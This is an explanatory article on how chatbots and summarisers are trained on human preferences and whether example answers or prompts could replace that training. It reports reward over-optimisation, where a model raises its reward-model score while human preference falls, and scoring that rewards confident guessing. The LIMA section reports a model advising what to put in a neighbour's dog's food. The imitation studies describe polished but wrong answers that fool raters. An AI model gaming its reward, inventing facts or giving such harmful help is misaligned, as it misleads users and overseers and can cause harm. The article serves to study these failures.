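# Why chatbots and summarisers are trained on human preferences, and what that training costs

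## How preference training works, and what a model does without it

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, to produce a base model. Nearly all the chatbots and summarisation tools in public use have been trained further, usually in part on comparisons, which are judgements that one of two outputs for the same prompt is better. Fine-tuning on comparisons is called preference training. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention when OpenAI credited it in the announcement of ChatGPT in 2022.

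Researchers disagree about how much preference training a useful assistant needs. Some think good example answers or a good prompt are enough. Others accept that comparisons between answers are useful, but doubt that developers need reinforcement learning or paid labellers to use them. These views differ on what each stage of training adds, so it helps to start with a model that has had none of these stages.

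### What a base model does with a request

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked two models, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. One was GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters, and the other was InstructGPT, the same model trained further on example answers and with RLHF. GPT-3 produced three more story requests instead of a story, including one about a schoolchild whose imaginary friend lets him travel in time. InstructGPT wrote the story, in which the frog is lost and exhausted and must find a means of transport.

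GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token of web pages, where a writing prompt may well appear in a list of writing prompts, so continuing with more prompts was not a malfunction. Similarly, when asked about the purpose of a list in a short piece of code, GPT-3 returned four multiple-choice options, as though the question came from an exam paper. These examples illustrate a tendency but do not measure it, because Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts to show the contrast, though they did not pick among the outputs. They note that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time.

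Stronger base models behave in much the same way. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a 2024 Meta model. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on that base, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models gave the right name, so the later training did not have to supply that fact, but it did change the text around it.

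Neither pair isolates the effect of comparisons, because InstructGPT and Tülu 3 both learned from example answers before any preference training. Lambert credits that earlier stage with the basic ability to respond in a question-and-answer format. The frog prompt shows what a model does with no tuning, but not how much of the improvement a developer could get from examples alone.

### Supervised fine-tuning

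The InstructGPT recipe has three stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains a model to respond to requests using prompts paired with example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write the answers. The contractors also wrote most of the roughly 13,000 prompts in the training set. At first they had to write prompts themselves because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the base GPT-3 models.

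This stage uses the same calculation as the original training, in which the model learns to give a high probability to each next token. Lambert describes two practical changes. Developers wrap every message in markers that identify its role, such as user or assistant, so that the model learns to continue from an assistant marker and finish with an end marker. They also leave the prompt out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict questions.

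An example answer gives the model one thing to imitate, but it doesn't show which of two passable answers a reader would prefer. The next stage collects those preferences.

### Comparisons and the reward model

To train a reward model, people rank several outputs for each prompt. The model learns to take a prompt and an output and return a score. Comparing the scores of two outputs predicts which one people would choose. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 training prompts and showed labellers between four and nine outputs at a time. A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so each ranking gave them between 6 and 36.

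The reward model is itself a language model. Developers take the model from the SFT stage, remove the final layer, which produces token probabilities, and substitute a layer that produces a single number. To train it they need a rule that connects scores with choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If the strength is the exponential of a score, $p = e^{r}$, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores:

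$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For a prompt $x$, a chosen output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$, the loss is then

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

which is small when the reward model has scored the chosen output well above the other.

Suppose a reward model gives two summaries of the same article scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$ is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a labeller will choose the higher-scoring summary. If the labeller chooses it, the loss is $-\ln 0.69$, or about 0.37. If the labeller chooses the other one, the loss is $-\ln 0.31$, or about 1.17, and the correction to the scores is more than twice as strong. Over many thousands of comparisons, these corrections produce scores that fit the labellers' choices as closely as the model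 allows.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both would change nothing. A single score therefore has no meaning until someone fixes a zero point. For InstructGPT, zero is the average score of the labellers' own example answers.

Lambert describes the Bradley–Terry formula as a useful approximation. It ranks every output for a prompt on a single scale from worse to better, so it cannot represent circular preferences or lasting disagreements between groups. If half the labellers always prefer one answer and half always prefer the other, the two answers get equal scores, just as they would if nobody had a preference. Labellers often disagree. OpenAI's agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models matched the choices of labellers whose judgements they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6%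 of the time. So a reward model gives a noisy estimate of what a particular group of people would pick.

### Optimising against the reward model

The last stage produces the finished assistant, using only prompts with no human labels, about 31,000 for InstructGPT. The model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Early RLHF models used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much any one update can change the model. The reward model gives one score to the whole output, and the next prompt starts afresh. Each InstructGPT model went through 256,000 of these rounds without further human judgement, which is a large part of a reward model's appeal.

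The score is not the whole of the reward. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, set the full reward as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to output $y$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the model it started from. Averaged over the trained model's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. The subtracted term is accordingly known as the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its size.

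According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty has two purposes. It keeps the model's outputs varied, because a model that put all its probability on one favoured kind of answer would move far from its starting point and be penalised. It also keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, for which its scores are reasonably reliable. When they tested different strengths of optimisation, light optimisation improved the summaries, as judged by labellers. Beyond a certain point, the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising while the labellers' actual preference fell, an effect called over-optimisation.

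For example, suppose a 50-token answer scores 1.2 and $\beta$ is 0.02, as in InstructGPT. If training has made each token 1.5 times as probable as it was under the SFT model, the logarithm of the ratio for the whole answer is $50 \times \ln 1.5$, about 20.3. Multiplying this by 0.02 gives a penalty of 0.41, which leaves a reward of 0.79. If training had made each token three times as probable, the logarithm would be 54.9, the penalty 1.10 and the reward only 0.10. A plainer answer that scores 0.4, and that the SFT model was just as likely to produce, has no penalty, so its reward is 0.4. Lowering $\beta$ lets the model gain more score, but it also lets the model move further from the SFT model and increases the risk that the score is wrong.

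The objective for the main InstructGPT models has one more term, which continues training on ordinary web text during reinforcement learning. Its purpose is to reduce the alignment tax, the loss of performance on other tasks that preference training causes. Developers can also repeat the process by gathering fresh comparisons of the newest model's outputs, fitting a new reward model and optimising against it.

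### Best-of-N sampling

A reward model is useful even without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws $N$ outputs for the same prompt, scores each with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. With $N = 4$ and scores of 0.4, 1.2, −0.3 and 0.9, the user sees the output that scored 1.2. The language model needs no further training, but the developer must generate and score $N$ outputs for every request.

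Raising $N$ is also a simple way to optimise harder. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality stopped improving sooner, and at a lower level, when summaries were selected by ROUGE than when they were selected by a reward model.

In a method closely related to best-of-N, the developer fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring outputs, as if people had written them. Lambert calls this rejection sampling, though Stiennon and colleagues use that term for best-of-N itself.

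### What "RLHF" covers

In the strict sense, RLHF is a procedure in which people make comparisons, a reward model learns from them, and reinforcement learning optimises the language model against the reward model. In everyday use, as Lambert observes, the name has spread to several overlapping methods of preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for instance, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Some developers keep the reward model and reinforcement learning but replace the human labeller with a language model, a method known as AI feedback.

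The loose use of "RLHF" matters when someone argues that RLHF is necessary. DPO trains on comparisons without reinforcement learning, so evidence that it improves a chatbot supports using comparisons but cannot show that reinforcement learning is necessary. Similarly, evidence from AI feedback cannot show that human labellers are necessary.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can use the same optimiser as preference training, but its reward comes from checking an answer. A program runs tests on a piece of code, or compares the result of a sum with the known result. Nobody states a preference, and the model has no learned estimate of preferences to exploit, although a badly written test can still pass bad work. The method suits mathematics and programming. A story about a frog has no correct answer to check against, and a summary can be checked only in part, because someone can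 compare its facts with the source but can't check whether it left out the right things.

### How the recipe changed

The method began outside language, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where Paul Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and chose the better one. A reward predictor learned from their choices, and the program learned to maximise the predicted reward. Two years later, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences*, with tasks such as summarising and continuing a text in a given style.

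Ziegler's summarisers mostly copied passages from the source, which the labellers liked but the researchers did not. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues treated this mismatch as a data collection problem. They gathered comparisons in large batches, gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and monitored how often labellers and researchers agreed. InstructGPT extended the approach in 2022 from summaries to whatever customers asked for, and the three stages became the standard method. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

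By 2024 developers were adding training stages and using much more data. The Allen Institute for AI, which published the full recipe for Tülu 3, began with SFT on about a million examples, most of them generated by other language models. It then trained the model on about a million comparisons and finished with a short run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts.

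That last addition became the main part of training in 2025. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that produces long chains of reasoning before it answers, started with more than 100,000 worked examples of reasoning and then went through large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its developers next fine-tuned it on selected outputs, three-quarters of them for reasoning problems and a quarter for general requests. They used reward models trained on preferences only in the final stage, alongside further verifiable rewards, to refine the model for general use.

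In the lecture slides *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) judges that the recipe has changed more in the past year than in the previous three. Developers now train many specialist models and combine them into one. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced the usual technique under the name multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student, which will become the product, writes its own answers, and a teacher that specialises in the subject of each answer supplies a training signal for every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each trained by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning against reward models. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), and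 the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists twelve.

The merger seems to lose little when the teachers share an origin with the student. In *MOPD* (2026), the merged version of MiMo-V2-Flash matched or beat the relevant teacher on most benchmarks. In experiments on a smaller model, training became unstable when the mathematics teacher was a stronger model with a different output distribution, and one variant collapsed after about 18 steps. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) combines six specialists that had diverged widely. Its method recovered 97.0% of their average gain over the student, compared with 42.3% for the best method that simply merges the models' weights.

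The training signal in this last step is a KL divergence, which RLHF uses to keep the model close to its starting point while it is trained to score well on the reward model. In distillation, the KL divergence is used to bring the student closer to the teacher. It is the entire objective in the final stage of Solar Open 2's training, where there is no reward model. Human preferences can influence such a product only through the models used to make it. Lambert's slides place the older recipes in the training of the specialist teachers.

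## The view that chatbots and summarisers need preference training

Much of the case for preference training comes from OpenAI researchers, who began making it in 2020 to explain why they trained a summariser on comparisons. It consists of six arguments about what a model fails to learn by imitating human text. They could support the strong claim that no amount of imitation would produce a good assistant, or the weaker claim that preference training is the best method found so far. The weaker claim could be true today but become false when someone finds a cheaper method.

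### Nobody can write a formula for a good summary

A computer can only optimise a quantity it can calculate. This is easy in chess, because the final position settles who has won. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers a list of six qualities: a good summary captures the essence of the post, and is clear, accurate, true to the post's purpose, concise and similar in style. Qualities near the top of the list counted for more, but the researchers told labellers that there were no "hard and fast rules" for weighing one against another. The researchers chose the same summary as each other about 73% of the time, and about 95% in cases they had discussed. They seem to have shared a standard they could apply together but had not managed to write down.

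The usual substitute for a formula was ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. If the reference is "The dog bit the postman", the summary "The postman bit the dog" gets a high score because it contains exactly the same words and three of the four pairs of adjacent words. "A pet attacked a mail carrier" gets zero because it shares no words with the reference.

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often labellers preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score. They did so about 57% of the time when both summaries came from the supervised models. When both came from the RLHF models, which wrote better summaries, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance.

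Log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that a supervised model gives to a summary, did no better. For pairs of summaries from the RLHF models, it agreed with labellers 50% of the time or less, and using a larger supervised model did not reliably improve this. SFT works by raising the log-probability of the example summaries, so it optimises a number that did not predict which of two fairly good summaries people would prefer.

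The reward model agreed with labellers on 62% of such pairs, which is not far above chance, but the researchers agreed with one another only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same RLHF model. The reward model also detected a kind of error that ROUGE misses. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

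The argument doesn't apply where somebody can write the formula. Lambert writes in his textbook, the RLHF Book, that preference training is largely for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, while verifiable rewards suit subjects where a program can check the answer. Without a formula, developers may still be able to use AI feedback instead of human labellers.

A reward model only approximates what people want. The OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, describes RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. Stiennon and colleagues measured one such gap by asking labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits shortened a summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model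 scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

### Imitation treats a synonym and an invented fact alike

SFT raises the probability of each token in an example answer. Suppose the example contains the word "large", and the model gives 30% probability to both "large" and "big". The loss on that word is $-\ln 0.3$, or about 1.2. If the example also contains "Tuesday", and the model gives 30% to both "Tuesday" and "Thursday", the loss on that word is also about 1.2. But a reader would not mind seeing "big" instead of "large", and might miss an appointment if the answer said "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday".

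Comparisons can show how much worse one error is than the other, even though each label records only which summary was chosen. If summaries with a wrong fact lose 90% of their comparisons with otherwise similar summaries, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a difference in score of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If summaries with a clumsy synonym lose 55% of theirs, the difference is about 0.2. The wrong fact then lowers the model's reward by about eleven times as much as the clumsy synonym does.

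A model trained by imitation also copies poor examples along with good ones. In the 2020 project, Reddit users had written the example summaries of their own posts, and labellers gave only 23% of these summaries the top overall score. In a standard dataset of news articles, labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked by hand. A model that imitated those reference summaries perfectly would do worse than a program that copied the first three sentences.

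Better data weakens both parts of this argument. Developers can pay for good examples or discard poor ones. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, cut about three million Reddit posts to 123,169, partly for quality. A model that matched careful writers exactly would also invent facts only as often as they do. But no real model matches its examples exactly, and the SFT loss does not train it to make harmless errors rather than harmful ones.

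### Judging is easier than writing

A person who cannot write a good sonnet may still recognise the better of two. If so, comparisons can train a model to write better than the people who supplied its examples, whereas imitation aims only to match them. Suppose one in ten of a model's outputs is better than anything the labeller would have written. A set of nine outputs then has a 61% chance of including at least one of these, and a labeller who recognises it will rank it first. Training on many such rankings makes good outputs more common, so the next round compares better outputs. Stiennon and colleagues expected this to matter most for tasks where a good demonstration takes great skill or a long time.

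Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a related result about models rather than people. To write without errors, a model must in effect reject every invalid output it could have produced, so writing well includes judging well. They imagine a test made up half of valid outputs and half of random errors, with the language model as the judge. An output counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They show that

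$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own outputs that are wrong and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of the test that it misjudges. The fraction is the number of possible valid outputs divided by the number of possible errors. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between how often outputs above the threshold occur in the model's writing and in its training text. Ordinary next-token training keeps $\delta$ small. If there are also far more ways to be wrong than right, a model that misjudges 5% of the test will make errors in at least about 10% of what it writes.

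For human labellers, the advantage shrinks when checking an answer takes as much work as producing it. To judge a summary of a long report properly, a labeller has to read the report, which may be most of the work of writing a summary. Comparisons also cannot make a model better than its examples if the model never produces anything better, because labellers can only choose among the outputs they see.

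### A model trained on human text never practises recovering from its mistakes

During SFT, a model predicts each token of an example from the human-written tokens before it. In use, it continues text it has written itself, including any mistakes. This mismatch is a form of distribution shift, and Stiennon and colleagues expected it to cause the most trouble in long outputs.

If a model cannot recover from its mistakes, the number of wrong tokens grows almost with the square of the answer's length. Suppose a model gets one token in a thousand wrong while the text so far resembles its training examples, and gets every token wrong after its first mistake. A 200-token answer will then contain about 19 wrong tokens on average, and a 400-token answer about 71. If the model could recover from each mistake at once, the averages would be only 0.2 and 0.4.

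Reinforcement learning gives the model this practice because it rewards the model's own outputs. An answer that starts badly and recovers can score better than one that continues badly.

Real text allows more recovery from errors than the calculation assumes, because a writer can correct one sentence in the next, and the web contains many such corrections. Kalai and colleagues also doubt that word-by-word prediction explains most false statements. They point out that people also speak one word at a time, and that the results in their paper hold for any model fitted to a distribution of text, however it generates its output.

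A model can also practise on its own outputs without anyone's preferences. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model corrects those outputs. Running DPO on a fixed set of comparisons between other models' answers uses preferences but gives the model no such practice.

### Imitation can teach a model to make things up

The argument that attracted most attention after the release of ChatGPT concerns hallucinations, which are plausible, confident statements that are false. Schulman presented it in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he described a base model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching the model how to use it. A fine-tuning example might pair a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "sci-fi". If the base model already has that fact, it learns to report what it has. Another example might pair a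 question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the correct answer. If that answer was never in the base model's training text, the example teaches the model to guess, even though the answer is correct.

The people who write examples do not know which facts the base model has, so they cannot avoid questions like the one about Han Solo. Training on a stronger model's answers has the same drawback. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more, because the answers would draw on facts the small models lacked.

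In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) took up Schulman's argument to explain why example answers were not enough. He gave more weight to the need for negative feedback. A learner who sees only correct answers can settle on a wrong rule if the teacher leaves out certain cases, but one who can try an answer and be told it is wrong will eventually discover the mistake. He was less convinced by the common explanation that imitation penalises valid rewordings, because supervised training works well in practice.

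Goldberg found Schulman's argument even stronger, but only for questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. The argument does not apply to creative writing or to tasks based on a supplied text, for which he thought supervised training was very effective. It therefore supports preference training for chatbots much more than for summarisers.

Feedback helps because a model that guesses will usually be wrong, and will lose reward until it learns to answer only when it is likely to be right. But a model that never writes "I don't know" can never be rewarded for it, so Goldberg suggested teaching the phrase with examples first. Schulman divided the work similarly, using examples to teach the model how to express doubt and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

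This works only if the scoring is right. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing then earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so training encourages the model to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold $t$ in the question. With $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, so the same guess earns $0.6 - 0.4 \times 9 = -3$ points on average, and answering has a positive expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, co-author Santosh Vempala argues that training after the base stage makes hallucination worse when it penalises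 "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

Schulman acknowledged that human comparisons are not an ideal source of such scores. According to The Decoder, he said a reward model predicts which of two answers is better but gives little indication of how much better or more correct it is. Labellers may lack the information to check a claim, and a long answer may be right except for one error in 100 lines of code. RLHF therefore depends on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right".

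The evidence for Schulman's argument is mixed. Base models hallucinate even before SFT. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in a training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. They think further training can remove such errors, and cite work in which RLHF, DPO and AI feedback reduced false claims such as conspiracy theories. They also cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on new facts at first lowered the rate of hallucination and later raised it. The later rise fits Schulman's argument.

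In the comments under Goldberg's note, one reader objected that OpenAI's supervised models made up less information than its RLHF models in the InstructGPT tests. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model, and by a small margin. Those tests measured made-up information in tasks based on a supplied text, so they do not show whether SFT teaches a model to guess when it must rely on facts it has learned.

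A developer could also stay with supervised training by first testing the base model on every question, then writing "I don't know" as the example answer wherever it failed. Someone or something would still have to mark the model's answers. Goldberg concludes that reinforcement learning is required, but he uses the term for any method with an external scoring function, which includes DPO and does not require human labellers. He suggested that a language model could score each answer by comparing it with a human-written one.

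Training since 2023 has reduced hallucination without eliminating it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports significantly fewer hallucinations from GPT-5 but calls the problem stubbornly hard to solve fully.

### Users and standards change

What counts as a good output depends on the product. When Stiennon and colleagues moved from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news articles, they told labellers to give less weight to flowing sentences and to whether the summary matched the author's intent. A developer who already collects comparisons can respond to such a change by asking for new judgements of the current model's outputs.

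New comparisons also keep the reward model reliable as the language model's outputs change. Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on all the labels gathered so far. Developers cannot find the current model's new faults from a fixed set of example answers.

Preference training only helps users if the labellers judge as users would. Of the 21 labellers who answered a voluntary survey for the 2020 project, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. For tasks on which people disagree about what is good, Stiennon and colleagues recommend hiring labellers from the groups the model will affect. Labellers' standards can also drift for reasons unrelated to the product. To detect this, the researchers had labellers compare the supervised model's summaries with the reference summaries in most batches, and the labellers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

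When the standard for a good answer changes, developers who can put the new standard into words may only need to edit the prompt or add some example answers, which can be quicker than collecting new comparisons. Some preferences also carry over without new data. The larger reward model, trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries, matched labellers' preferences between news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another.

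### Necessary in principle, or the best method so far

These arguments do not prove that preference training is necessary. Kalai and colleagues note that a base model that exactly matched an error-free body of text would make no errors, though it would need a prohibitive amount of training data. Similarly, unlimited example answers from excellent writers would meet most of the objections to imitation, if they included corrected mistakes and admissions of ignorance suited to the particular base model. Nobody has such data, so the arguments are about what a developer can achieve with a limited supply of examples.

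Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make a similar point about reinforcement learning. The strongest results have come from training a reward model on people's comparisons and then using reinforcement learning, although in principle a developer could train the language model directly on the comparisons and lose nothing. The reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and sampling new outputs from the language model adds none. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the better results and found most support for one that depends on judging being easier than writing. Where that is so, a reward model is simple enough to learn fairly easily, and reinforcement learning can search only among language models that score well on it. This makes reinforcement learning an efficient way to use comparisons,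 but only on problems where judging is easier.

The evidence against imitation also has a practical limit. Labellers preferred the RLHF summaries in the 2020 experiment, but Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality example summaries for the supervised models. These models had learned from summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts, so the experiment could not show how well a model would do by imitating skilled writers.

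## The view that good examples or a good prompt are enough

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how good a chatbot could become by imitating well-written answers alone. They fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. To explain why so few examples might be enough, they proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from its original training text, and later training teaches it which format to use with users.

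If the hypothesis is right, tuning mainly gets a base model to answer a question helpfully instead of continuing it in one of the other ways common on the web. A small set of examples should then be enough, and preference training would take more effort than needed to teach a style.

### LIMA: a thousand examples

The base model was Meta's LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction. They wrote another 200 answers themselves in the even tone of an assistant, and took the last 50 from a collection of language tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing.

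Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of chatbots available in April 2023. They preferred LIMA's answer or called a tie in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons. Because LIMA's figures include ties, they make it look stronger than its win rates would.

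The comparison of LIMA with commercial rivals doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because those rivals also had different base models and were trained on different examples. Isolating that effect requires comparing versions of one base model with and without preference training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The only rival built on LIMA's base model was a copy of Alpaca, which was trained on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Workers tended to prefer LIMA to this copy, which suggests that the quality of examples matters more than the quantity.

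Experiments on a smaller LLaMA model support this. Training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave the answers, but filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Variety also helped. LIMA's original examples included no conversations, and when Zhou and colleagues added 30, the share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. They argued that 30 examples could not have taught the model to converse, so it must already have had the ability.

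*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* also reports that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often produced a poor answer, and that good examples took so much effort to write that the method would be hard to scale up. The LIMA model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

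### URIAL: three examples in a prompt

If tuning only selects a style, a prompt might do the same without changing the model. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of tokens. They had Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts. At every position in each answer, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen.

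The tuned model's token was also the base model's most likely token at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly related to style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". Words that carried the facts of an answer usually matched. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

These percentages make the change look smaller than it is in use. The base model's first choice differs at 22.3% of positions, or about once every four or five tokens. In the experiment, the base model was given the tuned model's text at every position, but a base model writing alone would have to continue from its own choices. One early token can decide whether a request for a story about a frog gets a story or another request. A token that changes "can" to "cannot" also counts as a single difference, though it reverses the answer.

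Lin and colleagues then wrote a fixed 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, containing general instructions and three example answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. With the prompt, the base Llama-2-70b averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for Meta's RLHF version. Mistral-7b averaged 4.63 with the prompt and 4.44 after its developer's SFT. The smaller Llama-2-7b averaged 4.33 with the prompt, below its RLHF version's 4.47 but far above the 2.90 it scored without examples. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning may matter less when the base model is strong, but still expected it to be necessary for tasks such as coding and mathematics.

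### Where the prompt falls short

This did not hold for newer and stronger base models. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. OpenAI gave them access to the GPT-4 base model, which it had not released publicly.

| Base model | With URIAL, first turn | With URIAL, second turn | Developer's tuned version, first turn | Developer's tuned version, second turn |
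|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

On the first turn, the prompt beat the tuned versions of the two older models, which Lin and colleagues had tested. It fell more than a point behind the tuned version for Llama 3 in this table and exactly a point behind for GPT-4. The prompt did much worse on the second turn, partly because its examples had only one question and one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73.

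First-turn scores levelled off after about 10 to 30 examples in the prompt, whereas earlier work had found that summarisation, translation and classification benefit from many examples. Examples can show a summariser the one kind of task it will have to do, but they can cover only a few of the requests a chatbot will get.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some of URIAL's apparent success came from its sampling settings, which apply a penalty for repetition and then always select the most probable token. With the same settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt. Tuned models were much less sensitive to these settings, so a developer who relies on prompting has to choose the settings more carefully.

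With enough examples, fine-tuning on them worked better than putting them in the prompt. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods gave almost the same first-turn scores with up to 50 examples. Beyond that, fine-tuning kept improving the model, and with 4,000 examples the model came close to the developer's own tuned version. Zhao's results are therefore stronger evidence against relying on a prompt than against relying on examples.

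### Imitation can copy the style without the ability

Models trained to imitate ChatGPT showed that a good style can mislead human raters. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31, this training lowered the score of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 17 to 10 and that of the 13-billion-parameter version from 20 to 15.

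The imitators had learned what ChatGPT's answers look like. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time. The most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time, about as often as a second sample from ChatGPT. One imitator compared two reinforcement learning algorithms in a neat list with an introduction and a summary, but its explanation was entirely wrong. Workers without special knowledge could easily miss such errors.

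Gudibande and colleagues nevertheless partly support the superficial alignment hypothesis. They agree with Schulman that pretraining supplies most of a model's abilities and that modest fine-tuning teaches it to use them. Larger base models improved their results far more than extra imitation data did. But they dispute that a developer can catch up with a stronger product by copying its answers. Imitation worked better for one narrow skill. Training on 6,000 generated questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions raised the two LLaMA scores to 22 and 27.

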